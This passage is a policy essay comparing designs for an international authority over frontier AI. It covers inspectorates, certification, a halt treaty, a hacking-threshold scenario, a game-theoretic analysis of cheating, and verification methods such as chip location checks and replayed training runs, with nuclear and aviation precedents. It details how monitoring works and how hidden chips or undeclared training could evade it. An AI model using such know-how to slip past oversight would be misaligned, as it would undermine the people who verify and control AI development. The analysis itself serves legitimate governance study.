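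Better training methods would weaken this limit, as they would any threshold based on computing power. If researchers cut the operations needed tenfold each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations while staying within the treaty's limit. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. This makes it far more intrusive than a nuclear treaty, because inspectors would have to monitor some scientists' research as well as the location of chips.

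The penalties are also the harshest of any design. Governments would normally start with trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a forbidden project or destroy its computers by military force, even in a country that had never joined. MIRI admits the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

### The designs side by side

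Several proposals leave out practical matters such as budgets and voting. In those cases, the table assumes that the new body would copy the organisation it is modelled on.

| | Inspectorate | Certification of countries | Board of regulators | Joint laboratory | Halt treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All willing states | All willing states | Regulators from the main AI countries | States that share the cost | A coalition led by the United States and China |
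| Trigger | A project passes a set level of capability or computing power | A country applies, or its next audit is due | A member raises a concern | None for outside models | Training above 10^22 operations, with a ban above 10^24 |
| Powers | Inspect, test and perhaps restrict release | Audit and certify national oversight | Warn, recommend and review members | Do research, or in one version develop all frontier AI | Ban training and some research, monitor chips |
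| Access to models | Direct | Through national regulators | Whatever members share | Full for its own, by agreement for others | Direct, with checks on chips and training |
| Sanctions | Report to the Security Council | Bans on imports and chip sales | Published criticism | None against outsiders | Trade sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| Funding | Contributions from members, with rich countries paying more | The same | A host organisation | Contributions based on national income | Probably contributions from members |
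| Voting | Mostly by majority on a board of 35 | Elected council of 36, with two thirds needed for new standards | Consensus | One vote per country, mostly by majority | Not copied from an existing body, but the two leading powers would dominate |

The joint laboratory's entries describe the safety version unless otherwise noted. The monopoly version would also need most of the powers in the last column.

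If the authority's board decided by majority, countries that only use frontier models could outvote the United States and China, which build nearly all of them. That would make the authority more independent but give both countries a good reason to stay out. Requiring consensus would make it less independent but give them less reason to stay out. Trager and colleagues' proposal partly avoids the problem because its certificates have value only if large markets respect them, which gives the EU and Japan influence whatever the voting rules.

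These bodies could also exist together. Countries might create a board of regulators at a single summit, and the board could later ask an inspectorate to do its testing. In aviation, countries similarly accept common standards through one agency but investigate crashes and license airlines themselves.

### A model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks

Suppose governments have agreed on a threshold for hacking. A model crosses the threshold if it breaks into a realistic copy of a medium-sized company's network, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts. In March 2028, a developer in California finds that its new model succeeds in 13 of 20. The developer trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to release it in 30 days. The United States has joined whichever body exists.

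**The inspectorate** learns of the result from the American government, which has a treaty obligation to report it. Inspectors travel to California and repeat the test, because 20 attempts are too few for a decision this important. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold about one time in four. With 200 attempts, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The inspectors confirm the result, and the agency requires stronger safeguards and better protection of the weights before release. If the company refuses and the American government supports the company, the board can report the United States to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

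**The certifying organisation** leaves the model to the American regulator. Its standard obliges the regulator to delay the release until the developer has reduced the risk, and the regulator probably does so. If the regulator allows the release anyway, the organisation might not find out until the next audit, a year or two after criminals have started using the model. Taking away the country's certificate would hurt thousands of American exporters that had nothing to do with the decision, so members might hesitate to do it over a single mistake.

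**The board of regulators** could meet by video the next morning. Its American member would describe the weakness the model exploits most often, and the other members would tell their banks, hospitals and power companies to fix it. The board would advise the developer to wait 60 days. Only the members' own laws could force a delay, so the EU could order one in Europe while the model was released in the United States on the planned date. Foreign governments would still have four weeks to prepare. The Dutch company and the two banks in the earlier example of an escaped model did not have that time.

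**The joint laboratory**, in its safety version, could help design a filter against hacking requests and let other developers use it, but it could not delay the model's release. In the monopoly version, the private company would have had no right to train the model. The laboratory's own staff would have found the hacking ability, and its member governments would vote on what to do with it. They would have more time than any of the other bodies, though some would surely want to use the model for their own intelligence services.

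**Under the halt treaty**, the model is illegal before anyone tests it, because its training used 300 times the permitted number of operations. Inspectors should have noticed thousands of chips working on one job long before it finished. If they missed it, the coalition could demand that the company delete the weights. The hacking threshold hardly matters, since the training limit is meant to keep developers from building a model that reaches it.

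The example becomes harder if, six months later, a developer in a country outside the agreement publishes the weights of a model with the same score. The inspectorate has no right to enter. Members of the certification scheme can stop selling chips to the country, but this doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded. The board can warn its members, and the joint laboratory can study the model like anyone else. The halt treaty allows an attack on the developer's data centre, but it would come too late to remove the copies. Any of these bodies could have done the most good during the six months before the release.

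### Microsoft's programme: common tests and joint preparation

Some of that work needs no new organisation. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) asks each government for stricter domestic laws and closer cooperation between existing authorities. Its executive summary does not propose a new international authority.

Microsoft wants the law to require governments to test the most advanced models before release. It also wants limits on AI that develops better AI without meaningful human oversight. It says governments should have legal authority, before they need it, to intervene in stages, from demanding information and more tests to restricting a developer's computing power. These measures could affect Microsoft's own business, since it builds models, sells other developers' models and rents out the computers they run on.

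The first part of the international programme is testing. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, what counts as evidence and what qualifications evaluators need, and they would hold joint exercises. They could then recognise one another's results where their requirements and methods were equivalent. A British or Japanese authority could rely on the American test of the model in California instead of asking the company to repeat it. The network of testing institutes has not yet established this kind of mutual recognition.

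Microsoft also wants common rules on identifying customers, like those that make banks check who is opening an account. Cloud companies would check who was renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, and developers would check who was using its most dangerous abilities. If only some countries required this, a criminal group could rent computers in a country that didn't. The same information would help an inspectorate or the halt treaty, since both depend on knowing who has the chips.

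To prepare for serious incidents, countries would describe them in compatible terms and include the same basic information in their reports. Each would name a contact point, set up secure channels for warnings, and practise with other countries. In an exercise, a government might learn before a real attack that nobody at its contact point can read the technical report.

The company would benefit from parts of this plan. Mutual recognition would save it from taking the same test in many countries, and a large cloud provider can afford identity checks more easily than a small one. But the measures would also help its competitors. Governments could begin most of the international work without waiting for a treaty.

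Microsoft's programme comes closest to a board of regulators, though it would not create one. If the American contact point reported the model in California, the others would know whom to contact and how to read the test results. They would still have to decide who convenes the meeting and whether the developer has to wait for it to end.

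## Could such an authority work, and would the main powers accept it?

An international authority for frontier AI could work only if countries expected it to catch those that broke their promises. Even a government that wants an agreement may be tempted to cheat on it, as a simple two-country game shows.

### Why promises need checking

Suppose countries A and B each have a frontier developer, and each has promised that its developer will test every model before release. The table shows how well each country does, counting both safety and business, with A's result first.

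| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If only A skips the tests, its developer reaches the market first, so A gets 4 and B gets 0. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead and both are exposed to untested models.

A gets 1 more by skipping, whatever B does (4 instead of 3 if B doesn't skip, 1 instead of 0 if B does). The same is true for B, so both skip and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Just Security reports Yoshua Bengio's view that an international agreement is now in every country's rational interest. In this game he is right that each country gains if they all sign and comply, but each would still do better by breaking the agreement.

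Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a country that skips testing, and a country they catch incurs a penalty *F*. Skipping still gains 1 but loses *p* × *F* on average, so testing is the better choice only if *p* × *F* is greater than 1. The chance of detection must be above 50% if the penalty is 2, and above 20% if it is 5. If the penalty is 1 or less, even certain detection isn't enough.

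False alarms make cheating harder to deter, because honest countries also risk the penalty. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > 1. With a penalty of 2 and a 10% false-alarm rate, inspectors have to catch more than 60% of cheats.

Nobody could make the United States or China pay a fine, but if one cheated, the other could respond by skipping its own tests. If B learned that A had cheated and both skipped their tests the following year, A would get 1 that year instead of 3. This penalty of 2 would not require a court, but it would require B to discover the cheating.

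Skipping tests doesn't always benefit a government, although the game assumes it does. A government has its own reason to make developers test for loss of control, since the first victims would probably be in its own country. If its expected loss from damage at home were more than 1, it would require the tests even without inspectors. It would be more tempted to skip tests for abilities it may want for itself, such as breaking into foreign networks.

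### What inspectors could detect

Just Security judged early in 2026 that no credible means of verification existed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues were more hopeful in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which found that countries could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features inside chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The researchers also warned that much of the technology had not yet been built or stress-tested.

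| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centres | Small sites, and what any site is computing | Researchers already use it |
| Chip registers and location checks | Missing or moved chips | Chips sold before the register began | Partly ready |
| Monitoring devices on chips or cables | Undeclared training at a known site | Sites nobody has found | In development |
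| Visits by inspectors | Wrong chip counts, tampering, missing test records | What happens between visits | Practical, but no treaty gives inspectors the right |
| Repeating parts of a declared training run | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Training that nobody declared | Shown in research, not between rival states |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and skipped tests | Small projects with loyal or frightened staff | Available now where the law protects them |

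Location checks use a chip's response time to calculate the farthest away it could be. A trusted server sends a request to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy. Nvidia developed location software in 2025, but it is optional, so an owner can hide a chip by switching the software off.

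Checking a declared training run is more complicated. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. Afterwards, inspectors pick some stretches of the training at random.
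3. The developer loads the saved copies and the data for those stretches onto a secure computer that both sides trust.
4. The computer repeats each stretch and checks that it leads to the next saved copy, allowing for small differences between chips.

If the developer lied about 5% of the stretches, 14 random checks would have a 51% chance of exposing at least one lie, just enough for the game with a penalty of 2. Fifty checks would raise that chance to 92%. But the method can't reveal a second training run in a building that inspectors don't know about.

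Fingerprints could also help with the promise in the game. A testing institute could record the fingerprint of the model it tested, and inspectors could later compare it with that of the model running in the developer's data centre. If the two differ, the developer has released a model the institute didn't test. The change may only be a bug fix, so the agreement would have to say how much a developer can change a model before it needs another test.

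Weak methods are more useful in combination. If three methods each have a 30% chance of catching a cheat, and they fail independently, at least one will succeed 66% of the time. With a penalty of 2, none of them would be enough alone. In practice they may fail together, because a government that hides a data centre from satellites will also choose its staff carefully.

### Why limits on computing power wear out

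Most of these methods rely on finding chips, and they work best against projects that need large numbers of them. Training with 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. With cooling, they draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is enough to power a small town and is hard to hide.

Better training methods reduce those numbers. Epoch AI researchers estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a developer could match the same model two years later with about 4,000 chips and less than 6 megawatts. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the developer would need only 900 chips, which would fit in an ordinary office building.

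An authority could lower its computing-power threshold every year, but it would soon have to monitor universities and small companies. It could also switch to thresholds based on what a model can do, which don't become outdated in the same way, but inspectors would have to find a model before they could test it. Computing power is probably best used as a first filter for deciding where to inspect, as long as the most capable models still need the most chips.

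### What Washington has refused and what it has agreed to

The American government opposes new institutions. On 1 September 2026, the first day of a G20 meeting on AI in North Carolina, a White House official set out its plan to ask the other members not to create any. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, notes that Washington was asking members not to establish bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

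A year earlier, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, one of the hosts in North Carolina, had already told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Because the G20 works by consensus, American opposition is enough to keep a new authority out of the leaders' text in Miami. A set of principles like the British compact might have a better chance because it creates no organisation.

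Washington has been more willing to talk to China directly. The two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By 24 September, officials from the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under Trump. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls it the first between the two countries, but Biden's officials had met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

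Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week produced the only detailed written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, while China's statement uses "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had agreed on Trump's term.

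Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plan on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

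Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and talked about superintelligence without defining it. China said in its account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

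The next day, Bessent announced a more specific agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from the same interview: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the first rule but not the second. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published it.

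An incident channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other, since both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and had it working by the end of August. But governments choose what to send over such a channel, so China couldn't rely on it to learn whether an American developer had skipped its tests. The channel therefore doesn't raise the chance of detection in the game.

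The two countries also kept competing for chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures between the leaders alongside large disputes over chips and export controls. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami.

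### What China says it wants

China has said it supports an international institution. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed talks within the UN on creating one. It also called for testing based on levels of risk, more influence for developing countries, and an end to "exclusive groups" and supply restrictions that hold back other countries' AI. The last demand targets American export controls.

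During the September visit, Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Afterwards, China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026), and a government spokesperson said China was willing to continue the exchanges (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

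None of this commits China to inspections. Its new organisation in Shanghai has no announced inspection powers, and Chatham House doubts that China could accept outside access to training or model weights. Safety aside, a UN body would also suit China because many developing countries would probably vote with it.

Chip monitoring would be especially hard for China to accept, even if it planned to keep every promise about AI safety. Inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would also show the United States how well its export controls were working, and perhaps which smugglers to look for. The United States could offer to relax some controls on chips that stay in monitored facilities, but it tightened its controls in November.

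### One body or a network?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked at the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They found that a central body has more political power, avoids duplicated work and is easier for small countries to follow. But it may be slow, and hard to change once created. It also has to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept.

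They concluded that a well-designed body with a coherent set of tasks could do good, but that a badly designed one could be worse than having many separate bodies. They recommended watching whether the existing bodies began to organise themselves. Six years later, this has happened only partly, mainly among the testing institutes.

Kerry and colleagues call a central authority premature and prefer a "network of networks", modelled on the internet. If one body fails, another can do its work, and different approaches serve as experiments. They argue that no single government or organisation could master a technology this complicated and fast-moving. They expect countries that already share interests to cooperate most deeply, and larger groups to find less common ground.

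The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* similarly argues that existing bodies lack ways of working together, and that another organisation wouldn't solve that problem. It proposes a federation of national and regional institutes with common reporting standards, shared test methods, and regular checks on what each country has the capacity to do.

This is persuasive for science, testing methods and incident formats, but the internet is a poor model for verification. Engineers follow common protocols without being forced to because all network operators want messages to arrive, whereas a country in the prisoner's dilemma gains by breaking the rules. Kerry and colleagues acknowledge that the internet's designers had to add security later. This was largely because some users abused the network.

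A network also needs somebody with a legal right to enter the data centre, such as a national authority whose reports other countries trust, or inspectors from both rivals working together. Whoever does this need not also set standards, train officials and run conferences. A small body that only verifies would avoid some of the problems Cihon, Maas and Kemp found in large ones.

Countries could also start without the United States and China. The signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement could test open-weight models, pool incident reports and set common conditions for buying AI, but they couldn't inspect the most important laboratories. Their best hope would be to make membership attractive enough that developers asked their own governments to join.

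### Speed, capture, secrets and poorer countries

Critics say a new authority would arrive too late. At the New Delhi summit in February, Sam Altman said the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA. Just Security agreed with the aim but objected that it couldn't wait for a process like the "decade-long ratification arc" behind the nuclear agency. That overstates the delay. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in July 1957. But most countries without nuclear weapons didn't accept inspection of all their nuclear material until the 1970s.

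Larger memberships also slow negotiations. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months. A treaty could leave technical limits to a committee that can change them without new ratifications. But governments would have to trust the committee, which is harder when a limit could decide which company leads the market.

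Industry could also capture an authority, partly because the authority would need experts who have worked for developers. Industry leaders have already been invited to an intergovernmental meeting, the G20 in North Carolina, where the guest list included Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and Elon Musk was due to join by video. An authority could reduce the risk of capture by refusing industry money and making staff wait before they take jobs with developers. Capture by large states is harder to prevent. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget, and an AI authority without American money and cooperation could do little about American models.

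The fear that inspections could expose secrets has a real basis. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government. But inspectors can sometimes work without seeing everything. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its uranium centrifuges behind panels to protect the design, and the IAEA eventually accepted an arrangement that let it track the uranium going in and coming out. An AI inspectorate could similarly use a sealed computer that reports only whether a model passed a test, though both sides would first have to trust the computer.

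Poorer countries worry instead that safety rules will keep them from using or building AI. An authority that supervised only the largest developers would put almost no direct burden on Ghana or Bolivia, but import bans on countries with weak regulators could hurt poorer countries. In June 2025 the EU barred 142 airlines from 17 countries, many of them African, because it judged their national aviation authorities inadequate. An AI authority would have to pay to train regulators before it penalised countries that lack them.

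The Atlantic Council says that evaluation methods from a handful of countries may not show how a model behaves elsewhere, so governance could become "an exported product". Regional institutes would help with this and would also give poorer countries people who could question an inspector's report.

### What nuclear inspectors found and missed

The IAEA now applies safeguards in about 190 countries, with a safeguards budget of very roughly €150 million a year. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. Today nine do. Alliances, cost and American pressure explain much of the difference, but inspections also gave governments that stayed non-nuclear some assurance that their neighbours weren't building weapons.

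The International Atomic Energy Agency's worst inspection failure was in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre and checked the material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly in other buildings on the same site. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors ask about and visit undeclared places. More than 140 countries now apply it. An AI authority that checked only declared training runs would miss undeclared ones in the same way.

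Outsiders have sometimes been better than inspectors at exposing undeclared nuclear sites. An exiled Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, before Iran had declared it. That is a good reason to give whistleblowers a safe way to reach an AI authority from the beginning.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violation, but the penalty was too small to deter a government that wanted the weapon badly enough. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's plutonium didn't match its declaration, and it reported North Korea to the Security Council the next year. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some governments might value the most advanced AI as highly as North Korea valued the bomb.

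### What aviation audits changed

The UN's aviation agency dates from the 1940s, but it began compulsory safety audits only in 1999. Countries now meet, on average, about 70% of the audited requirements, and the agency publishes the results.

Thailand's case shows that an audit can have consequences. In June 2015 the UN agency announced a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. Japan, South Korea and China stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. The agency withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the United States restored the country's top rating only in April 2025.

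The audits were little help with the Boeing 737 MAX. The American regulator scored well in them, yet it approved the aircraft, whose faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. The regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's employees. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

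That week is good evidence for a network. Passengers were safer because foreign regulators didn't wait for the American one. The week is also a warning about certifying countries, because the United States would be home to both the developer and the regulator everyone else relied on, as it was with the 737 MAX. Foreign authorities could ground the aircraft because they controlled their own airports, but they don't have that control over a model running in a Californian data centre.

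### When rivals let inspectors in

The closest precedent for checks between Washington and Beijing is probably the treaty on medium-range missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. For decades, Moscow had rejected on-site inspections as spying. Under the treaty, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

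The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty because each got the same access and inspectors needed to see only certain objects. AI models are harder to monitor than missiles because they can be sent over a network. The treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

Still, the inspections ran for 13 years between countries with thousands of nuclear weapons pointed at each other. American and Chinese officials could try similar inspections at one or two declared data centres in each country, without creating a new institution that the White House could object to. They would first need to agree on a rule for the inspectors to check.
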